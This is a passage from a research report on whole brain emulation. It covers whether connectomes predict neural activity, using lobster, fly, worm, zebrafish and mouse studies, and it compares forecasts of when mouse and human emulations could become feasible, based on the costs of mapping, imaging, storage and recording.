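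The two human-scale models meet some of the minimum requirements for a brain emulation. They have about the right number of neurons, use point neurons and operate on the timescale of spikes. But they lack the accurate connectome that an emulation requires, and they reduce the brain's thousands of cell types to excitatory and inhibitory neurons in a few layers. A faster computer would let modellers add synapses, compartments or learning rules to these networks, but they still wouldn't know which neurons to connect.

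## Can a wiring diagram predict how a nervous system behaves?

The forecasts in the earlier sections depend on the 2008 roadmap's hypothesis that a complete database of the brain's parts and local rules is enough to emulate it, even if nobody understands the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom also say that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its unproven assumptions and experiments that could test them.

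In its general form, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always blame a model's failure on an incomplete database. The forecasts depend on a more specific version that experiments can test, in which the data researchers can realistically collect, mainly a connectome, are enough to determine what the model does.

### One rhythm from many circuits

The roadmap names a small circuit in the lobster as one of the few with models nearly as complex as the circuit itself. This circuit, in the stomatogastric ganglion, moves part of the animal's stomach. Its neurons fire in three bursts that always follow the same order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Neuroscientists know how these neurons are connected.

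Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely the circuit's properties must be set. They reduced it to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost dictates the receiving cell's voltage. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. They simulated every combination:

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

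About 20% of the circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the range found in the animals. These circuits included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to extremely strong. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was almost always weak.

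Neuroscientists call this many-to-one relationship degeneracy, and because of it, a recording of the rhythm isn't enough to identify the circuit that produced it. The simulations also showed that, with the same seven synaptic strengths, some combinations of neurons produced a normal rhythm, some produced the bursts in the wrong order, and some left two of the cells silent. Even a perfect map of this circuit, with the exact strength of every synapse, would therefore not be enough to predict its rhythm.

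Degeneracy makes emulation easier, because a modeller doesn't have to find the animal's exact values if many others work equally well. But guessing won't find a working set for a large brain. If a brain consisted of ten such circuits, each of which had to work independently, a random choice of values would succeed about three times in 10¹⁷ tries. Modellers therefore need data to guide their search for good values.

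Two circuits that behave alike under one condition may also differ under another. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons that behave equivalently in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance. The real circuit produces different rhythms when different neuromodulators act on it, so Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a model to reproduce several of these rhythms could rule out many of the 452,516 candidates.

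Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of model circuits can show how much real lobsters differ. The doubt is reasonable, because each model neuron has a single compartment and evolution may use only a few of the solutions that work. But even if all lobsters are alike, someone building an emulation can't tell from the rhythm alone which of the working solutions they use.

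### How many neurons must researchers record?

Recordings of individual neurons narrow the choice much more than a rhythm does. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used pairs of artificial networks to study how many neurons need to be recorded. In each pair, the "teacher" network represents the animal and the "student" network represents the model. The student has the teacher's wiring but starts with the wrong neuron properties.

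When they trained the student to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with internal activity quite different from the teacher's. When they trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons usually matched too. The number of recordings needed depends mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, and much less on how many neurons it has.

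A wiring diagram could plausibly help predict how a nervous system behaves because it removes most of the unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million possible connections. If the wiring is known and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 values remain. In the fly's visual system, for example, knowing the preferred direction of one cell type helped Lappalainen and colleagues identify the versions of their model that were also right about two other cell types.

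Recordings of a few neurons can be misleading about how a circuit works if its wiring is unknown. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues built two artificial circuits that add up a signal over time (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*). One sustains its activity through feedback between neurons, while the other passes activity along a chain without feedback. They fitted a standard model to recordings of 5% of the neurons in each circuit. The model reproduced the recorded activity very well in both cases, but it used feedback even for the chain, which has none. A model with only a few units can't hold a signal for long by passing it along a chain, so fitting produces a model with feedback instead. Qian and colleagues conclude that researchers should check such models by disturbing the neurons directly.

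A correct connectome would have exposed the error by showing a chain. But real connectomes are less reliable than the ones in the theory. The student in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's experiments has perfect wiring and the right type of equation for every neuron, whereas the fly maps assign only about 40% of synapses to known neurons at both ends, omit gap junctions and get some neurotransmitters wrong. The theory's "small subset" is therefore best read as a minimum.

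### What the wiring does predict

Much of the evidence that wiring matters comes from experiments in which a fly model works with the real connectome and fails with a shuffled one. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found that such comparisons can be unfair. Modellers usually adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then give the shuffled network the same values. For example, Shiu and colleagues set the synaptic strength in their fly brain model so that sugar would drive the feeding neuron MN9 through the real wiring, but nobody looked for a strength that suited the shuffled versions.

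Liu repeated the comparison for three fly circuits, tuning each wiring separately. In the mushroom body, where flies store smell memories, Liu also restricted the values to those consistent with independent measurements. Some conclusions held up:

- Flies have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. In 88% of the settings in which the model learned well, keeping them separate improved its memory, and mixing them never did.
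- The circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing worked properly only with its real layout, under every method of comparison.

Another conclusion reversed when the values were restricted to realistic ones. Before that, memory accuracy was 9 percentage points higher with the real connections from the Kenyon cells to their output neurons than with shuffled ones, even when Liu tuned each version separately. With realistic values, it was 9 points lower. The result depended on how many of the active Kenyon cells belong to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, but at that share the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Since real flies do learn, the model must lack something important.

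The ordinary comparison also gave a misleading result for a mirror image of the visual system's wiring. With values tuned for the original wiring, the mirrored network ranked below a scrambled network in all 50 versions of the model. Liu constructed other values that let the mirrored network perform almost as well as the original.

Wiring only partly predicted activity in the untrained fly model of Minnick and colleagues. Connections lead from the fly's smell receptors to almost every neuron in the nervous system, but only 4% of those neurons fired after a brief simulated odour. The wiring predicted the order in which they fired reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.59. The number of excitatory synapses between two brain regions also predicted how strongly one would drive the other, with a correlation of 0.65. These correlations are well below 1 even though the model sets the strength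 of each connection by its number of synapses. In a living fly, connection strengths also depend on receptors and recent activity, so synapse counts presumably predict less.

Synapse counts are even less useful in mammals. The table uses counts from *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, where a connection means that one neuron has at least one synapse onto another.

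| Map | Connections | Synapses | Synapses per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2,186 | 7,970 | 3.6 |
| Fruit fly larva | 63,545 | 234,958 | 3.7 |
| Mouse visual cortex (excitatory neurons) | 520,477 | 610,261 | 1.2 |

Most connections between excitatory neurons in this part of the mouse cortex consist of a single synapse, so the number of synapses gives almost no indication of which connections are strong. Their size is more informative. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. Connection strength increased roughly linearly with synapse size. Since electron microscope images show the size of every synapse, modellers can use it to estimate strengths throughout a connectome. But Holler and colleagues tested only one kind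 of connection, between pyramidal cells in the upper layers, and modellers can't tell from size how a synapse's strength changes during a rapid series of spikes.

The MICrONS project (2025) recorded the activity of an estimated 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the cubic millimetre of tissue containing them. Matching the recorded cells to the mapped ones takes time, and *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a set of nearly 12,000 matched excitatory neurons. In a companion study, Ding and colleagues found that among neurons whose branches run equally close together, those that respond to similar features are more likely to connect. Wiring in the mouse cortex therefore reflects function, but this is a tendency across many pairs, and predicting what a particular neuron responds to is harder.

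Models do better when they combine the wiring with other data. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons, using connectome data, measurements of synapses and cell types, and electrode recordings. They trained it on responses to brief displays of moving stripes, which took 6.5 hours on one GPU. The trained model also reproduced responses to new contrasts and natural scenes. This is good evidence that it did more than fit the training data, although it still needed recordings from the brain area it represents. Training mainly reorganised the inhibitory connections, which Holler and colleagues did not test.

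### ZAPBench and the zebrafish

The larval zebrafish is transparent, and it is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record the activity of single cells throughout the brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turns one such recording into a public benchmark for predicting brain activity.

The researchers held the head of a six-day-old fish in place for two hours and showed it nine kinds of visual scene. In one, stripes moved beneath the fish and it swam as if against a current. A microscope recorded 71,721 neurons every 0.914 seconds. Each entrant's model receives either four frames of activity (about four seconds) or 256 frames (about four minutes), and must predict the next 32 frames (29 seconds) for every neuron. The score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and recorded brightness. Models train on 70% of the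 data from eight scenes, and the ninth is reserved for testing.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts each neuron's usual response to whatever the fish is seeing at that moment. Most models had lower average errors across the scenes than either method. But with four frames of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the usual-response method at the 32nd frame. With 256 frames, the models beat it, and most performed about equally well.

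Most of the models work from a separate brightness trace for each neuron. Among these, models that combined information from different neurons did not clearly outperform models that predicted each neuron from its own past. A connectome shows how neurons influence one another, so if the activity of 71,720 other neurons doesn't improve a prediction, the connections to them may not help much either. But with four frames of context, the best model was one that predicts the whole video and so can draw on many neurons at once. Its advantage may come from the other neurons or from details of the image that the traces leave out. Lueckmann and colleagues think the trace-based models may not use the information from other neurons well, and they expect the wiring to help.

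The slow recording may be part of the problem. In the fly model of Minnick and colleagues, a signal travels from the smell receptors to the leg motor neurons in 24 milliseconds. Even if signals cross a fish's brain several times more slowly, they can pass through many synapses between two frames, which hides the effect of any single connection. The scoring also favours cautious predictions, because it penalises a model that predicts a real burst of activity a few frames too early both for the false burst and for the missed one.

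It is not yet known whether the connectome improves the predictions, because the models tested so far did not use it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a newer model for the benchmark that makes up for the missing map by estimating from the recordings how neurons affect one another. Researchers are now mapping the fish's wiring from electron microscope images of the same brain, taken after the recording. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, estimates that proofreading the map of what is probably the same fish, with about 140,000 neurons, will take 35 person-years. If it is the same fish, the ZAPBench recording covers only about half of its neurons.

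*A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes another fish, seven days old, with 30 million synapses and more than 180,000 cell bodies in the brain and the front of the spinal cord. The computing estimates previously lacked this synapse count. By the calculation used for the fly, a time-based point-neuron model of the fish needs about 1.5 teraFLOP/s, compared with 2.5 for the fly. The researchers also used genetic labels to identify more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. Such labels could prevent errors like the software's wrong prediction for the fly's APL neuron.

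### What changes in a larger brain

| | Worm and fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | most neurons have a counterpart in other animals | neurons correspond only as types |
| Cell types | worm: 118 for 300 neurons; fly: over 8,400 for 139,000 | about 5,300 for 70 million neurons |
| Learning | changes connections within a largely fixed layout | also adds and removes synapses in much of the brain |
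| Dendrites | short and simple in the worm, more varied in the fly | large and branched in many cells, some producing their own spikes |
| Neurons recorded at once | about half in the worm | about 1 million, or 1.4% |

Worm and fly researchers can record a neuron in one animal and look up its connections in another. This isn't possible for most mouse neurons, because no cell in a second mouse corresponds exactly to the recorded one. Mouse researchers therefore need activity and wiring from the same animal, as in the MICrONS dataset, and so far they have both for well under 1% of a mouse brain.

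Cell types, however, may make the mouse easier to emulate. The Allen Institute's 2023 atlas sorts the mouse brain's cells into about 5,300 types, which is about 13,000 neurons per type, compared with about 17 per type in the fly. If neurons of one type have similar electrical properties, measuring a few of them could provide values for thousands of others. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because researchers distinguish fly types mainly by shape and connections, and mouse types by which genes are active. But the number of properties to measure doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of neurons.

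Learning limits the shortcut of using average values for each type of neuron. Researchers know where smell memories form in the fly and roughly how the synapses change. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens the mushroom body's output synapses when dopamine arrives, and the simulated fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached. But what the fly learned depended on the odour only after they had weakened one class of synapses in the smell pathway. In a mouse, synapses change with experience in most of the brain, and two neurons of the same type may have learned different things. Average values might therefore be enough to emulate a typical mouse, but not a particular mouse with its memories.

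Dendrites add unknowns within each cell. Where a dendrite can produce its own spikes, the effect of a synapse depends on which neighbouring synapses are active at the same time, so a single strength value cannot describe it. A connectome records where each synapse lies on the dendrite, but not the ion channels around it.

Recording coverage is the hardest of these problems to avoid. The mouse's 1.4% coverage is lower than the 5% at which Qian and colleagues found the wrong mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues think connectomes of ever-larger brains are becoming feasible, but that recordings of single cells will cover only a small part of those brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers will therefore have to infer how most mammalian neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

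### Is the worm's failure evidence about mammals?

A pessimist can argue that the worm was the easiest case, with only 300 neurons and about ten mapped connectomes, yet no model reliably predicts its behaviour. The data missing for the worm, such as those on receptors, neuromodulators and the electrical properties of cells, are also missing for the mouse, which has over 200,000 times as many neurons.

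An optimist can reply that the worm is unusual. Most of its neurons don't appear to spike, and they are hard to reach with electrodes, while researchers have recorded thousands of mouse neurons in slices. Signals that diffuse between cells may also matter more in an animal a millimetre long. Many of the worm's neurons are the only ones of their kind, so errors in modelling them can't cancel out as they may partly do across the thousands of similar cells in a mouse's brain. The worm projects were also small and short of money.

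How much the worm projects' failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they were to fail even if the approach works. Suppose someone gives even odds that a connectome plus measurements of each cell type is enough to emulate a mammal. They think the worm projects had an 80% chance of failing by now if it is enough, for lack of data and money, and a 95% chance if it isn't. Their confidence should then fall from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%. Someone who thinks the worm should have been easy, and so replaces the 80% with 30%, should drop to 24%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the higher estimate seems more reasonable, because no project ever had the measurements that the approach requires.

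The signal atlas of Randi and colleagues is better evidence than the abandoned projects because it tests the wiring directly. The connectome predicted the responses poorly, even in mutants that lacked most neuropeptide signalling. This is strong evidence against using wiring alone, but weaker evidence against combining wiring with measured cell properties, which nobody has tried for a whole worm. Results from the fly contradict the most pessimistic reading, since Shiu and colleagues correctly predicted the results of most of their feeding and grooming experiments after adjusting one value. The fly's neurons are also more like a mammal's than the worm's are, because many of them spike. The failures in the worm are therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts that count only connectomes and computers, but they are weak evidence that mammals can't be emulated.

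### Can rules from small animals be transferred?

Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to start with detailed studies of small animals works only if some of the findings also apply to mammals.

Some rules don't transfer from one species to another. Shiu and colleagues treat glutamate as inhibitory, which is correct for most of the fly's brain and for the lobster's stomach circuit. In the mouse, glutamate is the main excitatory neurotransmitter, so the same rule would reverse the effect of most synapses in the cortex.

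A rule about molecules would avoid this mistake. Glutamate's effect depends on the receiving cell's receptors, so a rule that starts from the receptor gives the right sign in both animals. Hodgkin and Huxley's squid equations are an encouraging precedent, since modellers use the same form of equation for mammalian neurons, with new values for each type of channel.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes learning such rules systematically. Researchers would measure a cell's structure and molecules, record how it responds to controlled disturbances, and train a program to predict the responses from the structure and molecules. The program would only need to find values that have the same overall effect as the true values for every channel and receptor, so degeneracy would be less of a problem. The paper contrasts this with Lappalainen and colleagues' training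 method, which may need new values when the task changes. The obstacle is that no standard dataset yet combines measurements of molecules, fine structure and responses to disturbances in the same tissue.

Even a rule based on molecules could fail in a larger animal. Training data from flies doesn't include mouse pyramidal cells, which have thousands of synapses and receptors that let their dendrites produce their own spikes. Before mapping a whole mouse brain, researchers could check this fairly cheaply by training the program on one species and testing it on neurons from another. Zebrafish would be a useful intermediate step because they are vertebrates and their glutamate neurons are excitatory, as in the mouse.

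Janelia, which helped to produce the fly connectomes, is shifting its focus from flies to *Danionella*, another tiny transparent fish, according to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). It wants to watch an entire brain at work during complex behaviour such as social interaction. Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, calls the project "a big, risky bet". Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more.

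## What dates follow when mapping and recording are counted too?

A forecast for the mouse has to cover mapping and recording as well as computers, and each of them follows its own trend.

### The price per neuron

Forecasters usually give the cost of a connectome in dollars per neuron, covering every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. In a short summary of their findings, they show the cost falling to about $1 by 2030. The table multiplies these costs by the number of neurons in each brain.

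| Price per neuron | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 (zebrafish, recent) | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (hoped for by 2030) | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The $100 figure is plausible for a small fish. Schons writes that recording and mapping a larval zebrafish have together cost more than $10 million since 2019, or at least $100 for each of its roughly 100,000 neurons.

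The $1 figure is much less certain. The price fell by a factor of 165 between 1986 and 2024, or tenfold every 17 years. At that pace, it would reach $1 in about 2058. Reaching it by 2030 would require two tenfold falls in six years, almost six times the historical pace. The forecast therefore depends on new methods, mainly software that takes over the proofreading.

Prices per neuron are also hard to apply across species, because a mouse neuron accounts for about eight times as much brain tissue as a zebrafish neuron, and a human neuron for about 17 times as much. If cost scales with volume instead, the zebrafish price is $125 million per cubic millimetre, and a mouse connectome costs $55 billion rather than $7 billion. Proofreading times support the higher figure. According to Schons, proofreaders spend 20 to 30 minutes on a fly neuron but 40 hours or more on a large mouse neuron, and proofreading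 alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as affordable. In their summary, Zanichelli and colleagues set the budget at $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, which allows about $14 per mouse neuron and just over $1 per human neuron. Schons uses $1 billion for both species in one calculation, which allows only about one cent per human neuron. If costs follow the historical trend, the $100 billion human budget would be enough in about 2057 and the $1 billion budget in about 2091.

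### The 2023 estimate for a mouse

Several later estimates for the mouse start from a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Other authors quote its figures in different forms. The table combines the figures given by Schons and by E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops molecular labels for tracing neurons.

| Stage | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
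| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion | about 10 years |

The ten years for proofreading are inferred from Schons's total of up to 17 years, which leaves ten after the first two stages. At the $2 billion a year that E11 Bio quotes for proofreading, ten years would cost $20 billion, near the top of the range.

Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the Wellcome estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same source for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". That figure doesn't strictly contradict the $7 billion to $21 billion that Schons reports, but anyone who sees only the lower figure will greatly underestimate how expensive a mouse connectome looked in 2023.

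Proofreading is expensive because even rare tracing errors have large effects. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each image covers a layer 20 nanometres thick. Software that loses track of the axon once in 10,000 images will break it into about six pieces. Every synapse beyond the first break then belongs to a fragment without a cell body until a proofreader reconnects it.

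### What AI tracing has changed

In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that joins fragments of neurons automatically. It generates many possible combinations of the fragments. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had verified, then checks whether each result has the shape and branching of a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading became 84 times faster on high-quality images, but caution that other researchers still have to confirm this on different datasets.

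Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would take 6.5 million hours and cost $65 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume. Without PATHFINDER, the same work would cost $5.5 billion, which is close to the lower end of the Wellcome range. Even with PATHFINDER, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion.

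For the mouse, this would reverse the order of the costs. With the Wellcome figures for the other stages, the total falls to about $1.2 billion, of which proofreading makes up only 6%. Schons is more optimistic. He sees a path to a full mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he expects the first one to cost "in the low hundreds of millions". Reaching either of his figures would require imaging, software tracing and proofreading to all become cheaper.

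E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination, which works like a barcode. If a section is missing or damaged, software can use the barcodes to match the pieces of each neuron on either side. In a test on 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But a whole-brain map would need a barcode in almost every neuron, and one of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells.

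### Microscopes and storage

Once software does most of the proofreading, imaging takes up most of the time. Forecasters measure imaging in microscope-years, the work one microscope does in a year of continuous operation. The next table compares three methods, based on a mouse brain volume of 500 cubic millimetres. The human figures come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong.

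| Method | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes with 91 beams | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy at its 2025 speed | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 7 | 16,000 |

Expansion microscopy is currently slower than the best electron microscopes, but it uses far cheaper equipment. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours at a resolution fine enough to trace neurons. Another system scans 56 times as many points per second, but its resolution is too coarse for tracing. The last row assumes that engineers can combine the second system's speed with the first's resolution, which nobody has yet done.

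Even the first row is a projection. Zanichelli and colleagues only calculate how long the mouse scan with electron microscopes would take, although the memo describes it as if it had already happened. They also give a less favourable estimate of 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, which is about three times as much work.

The largest mapping programme so far covers far less than a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committed $150 million over five years to 11 projects. Two of them each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2% of the whole. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have affected the Harvard-led one in early 2025, though the work appears to be continuing without NIH money. Forecasts based only on technical trends leave out such interruptions.

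The images also need 2 petabytes of storage per cubic millimetre, at a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per point.

| Brain | At 10 nanometres | At 25 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 80 terabytes | 5 terabytes |
| Mouse | 1 exabyte | 64 petabytes |
| Marmoset | 11.6 exabytes | 0.74 exabytes |
| Human | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 128–180 exabytes |

An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes. The coarser resolution reduces the data by a factor of 16, but the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so the image would show them only two points wide. Researchers generally want a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres.

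Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that makes such images up to 128 times smaller without spoiling the tracing. At that ratio, the images would take up 8 petabytes for a mouse brain and about 20 exabytes for a human brain. To image a human brain in one year, a laboratory would have to transmit about 5 terabits of compressed data per second. Detectors at the particle physics laboratory CERN produce 400 terabits per second after filtering. Storage is therefore unlikely to delay a mouse connectome, though it adds to the cost of a human one.

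### How quickly recording improves

In 2011, Stevenson and Körding found that the number of neurons researchers can record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. From such trends, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain may become possible in "between two decades and a century", or roughly 2041 to 2121.

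The range is wide partly because researchers measure progress in different ways. The largest mouse recording so far covers a million neurons, each measured twice per second. Recording the spikes of the whole brain would mean measuring 70 million neurons about 200 times per second. The next table extends four published growth rates forward from 2025. The first two count only neurons, which requires a 70-fold improvement. The other two multiply the number of neurons by the measurements per second, which requires a 7,000-fold improvement.

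| What grows | Pace | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, trend published in 2011 | doubling every 7.4 years | about 2070 |
| Neurons recorded at once, last 25 years | 100-fold in 25 years | about 2048 |
| Measurements per second, since the 1980s | fivefold per decade | about 2080 |
| Measurements per second, since 2008 | 100-fold in 17 years | about 2058 |

The second rate comes from the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, and the last two from Zanichelli and colleagues.

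These dates are probably too early, because the largest recordings use light, which scatters in brain tissue. Microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The trend could therefore continue for some time as researchers record more of the neocortex, which has 8.6 million neurons, and then stall because most of the brain is out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues consider imaging every neuron in a living mouse physically infeasible with current approaches. The only exception they mention is "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the brain, which they call speculative.

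For humans, the extrapolation hardly makes sense. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a single high-density probe. At one doubling every 7.4 years, reaching 86 billion neurons would take about 220 years.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* predicts that researchers could plausibly record whole brains of fewer than a million neurons, spike by spike, within the next few years. Microscopes can already image about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, but too slowly to separate spikes. The fly's brain is harder to image because the air-filled tubes that supply it with oxygen scatter and distort light. After removing some of the tubes, researchers imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but the resolution was too coarse to separate many of the cells.

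### Igarashi's dates for the mouse, marmoset and human

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), Jun Igarashi combines computing with biological data. Igarashi works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and, as the University of Electro-Communications (2025) notes, co-wrote the paper on the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex. The forecast draws on four trends:

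- the speed of supercomputers;
- the classification of brain cells into types;
- connectomics;
- large-scale recording of neural activity.

From these, Igarashi estimates that a whole-brain simulation "at the cellular level" could be possible around 2034 for the mouse and around 2044 for the marmoset, a small monkey. A human simulation would probably come after 2044.

"Cellular level" implies that the model represents individual neurons, but it must also require more than that. In an earlier paper, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, Igarashi and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate 6 billion neurons in a sheet with more than a third of the area of the human cortex. They estimated that a model of the human cortex and cerebellum would need at least four times the computing resources, and they expected the exascale machines of the 2020s,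 about 100 times faster than K, to run a realistic spiking model of the whole brain. RIKEN has since presented a simulation of 86 billion neurons on Fugaku as "human-scale".

Yet Igarashi writes in the 2025 paper that nobody had simulated the whole human brain by 2024, because both computing power and measurements of the brain were insufficient. A network with the right number of neurons evidently doesn't count as a whole-brain simulation. The forecast must therefore be for a model based on measured cell types and wiring, which is closer to an emulation than the word "simulation" suggests.

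The largest dense map of mouse brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre, and the NIH projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres by 2028. If the mapped volume keeps growing tenfold every three years, it will reach a whole mouse brain in about 2033, close to Igarashi's date of 2034. Computing power should not cause a delay, since today's GPUs can already run a mouse model of point neurons. But if the number of neurons recorded at once keeps doubling only every 7.4 years, it will reach just 2.3 million in mice by 2034, about 3% of the brain. The 2034 date is therefore realistic only if the simulation can do without recordings of most of its neurons.

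The same pace of mapping would give a marmoset connectome by about 2036, eight years before Igarashi's date of 2044. A marmoset brain has nearly 12 times the volume of a mouse brain, so a gap of ten years between the two species implies that the limiting resource grows tenfold every 9.4 years. This is much slower than computing power per dollar, which grows tenfold in about six years, and much faster than the number of recorded neurons, which takes about 25 years. Memory bandwidth has a similar rate, growing tenfold in 9.8 years, but the match may be a coincidence because different resources could be limiting for the two species. If the same rate held, the human, with about 200 times the brain volume of a marmoset, would follow 22 years after the marmoset, in 2066.

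### Current forecasts compared

Schons bases his forecasts on dozens of conversations with experts and on "guesses informed by technological trendlines". He expects an accurate, well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says his error bars are high, and that the costs could easily be ten times greater and the dates ten years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human.

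His budget for a human emulation appears to assume that mapping will become much cheaper. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than the tens of billions he allows for the entire emulation.

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has the earliest target date for emulating a mouse. In March 2026 it set itself a target of two years.

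| Forecaster | Species | Date | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues | under a million neurons | "within the decade" | an emulation |
| Schons | under a million neurons | 2029–2034 | an accurate, well-validated emulation |
| Eon Systems | mouse | 2028 | an emulation, without a stated standard |
| Igarashi | mouse | about 2034 | a simulation at the cellular level |
| Schons | mouse | 2030s, possibly 2040s | a convincing emulation of a generic mouse |
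| Igarashi | marmoset | about 2044 | a simulation at the cellular level |
| Igarashi | human | later than 2044 | a simulation at the cellular level |
| Schons | human | late 2040s, possibly 2070s to 2090s | a convincing emulation of a generic human |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | human | a year or more after AGI | an emulation of a particular person that can learn |

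Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

### Which differences are only about definitions?

Estimates for the fly differ between "nearly done" and 2034 almost entirely because they define emulation differently. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues already comes close to the minimum requirements for an emulation. Schons's definition is much stricter. It requires the model to match the animal in tests, which takes recordings of the whole brain that don't exist yet.

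Schons and Igarashi agree on the mouse more than their wording suggests. If a cellular-level simulation runs in 2034, researchers will still have to fit it and compare it with living mice before it convinces anyone. That could take several years and still fall within Schons's ten-year margin. Their dates for the human brain don't conflict either, since "later than 2044" sets no upper limit. Sandberg's 2014 model, whose median date is 2064 among the scenarios that succeed, is also consistent with both.

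Eon's target is harder to reconcile with the others. If the company needs an accurate connectome and spends one of its two years on imaging, it would need about 80 of the fastest electron microscopes, or seven expansion microscopes of a kind nobody has built. Proofreading would then take more than 3,000 people the second year, even with PATHFINDER. If Eon instead generates the wiring from statistics, two years may be enough, because the Fugaku team has already simulated the mouse cortex that way. The target is therefore either far too early or refers to something that most of the other forecasters wouldn't call an emulation. Eon's Philip Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, who expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s.

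The memo's author and Schons disagree about how much AI would speed up the work. The memo's author broadly accepts Schons's dates for a world without AGI. But if AGI arrives between 2031 and 2036 and a human emulation takes one or two years more, the emulation could exist by 2032 to 2038, at least ten years before Schons expects one. A looser definition can't explain the earlier date, because the memo sets a higher standard than Schons does: its emulation has to copy one person's memories and keep learning.

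### How much could AI shorten the wait?

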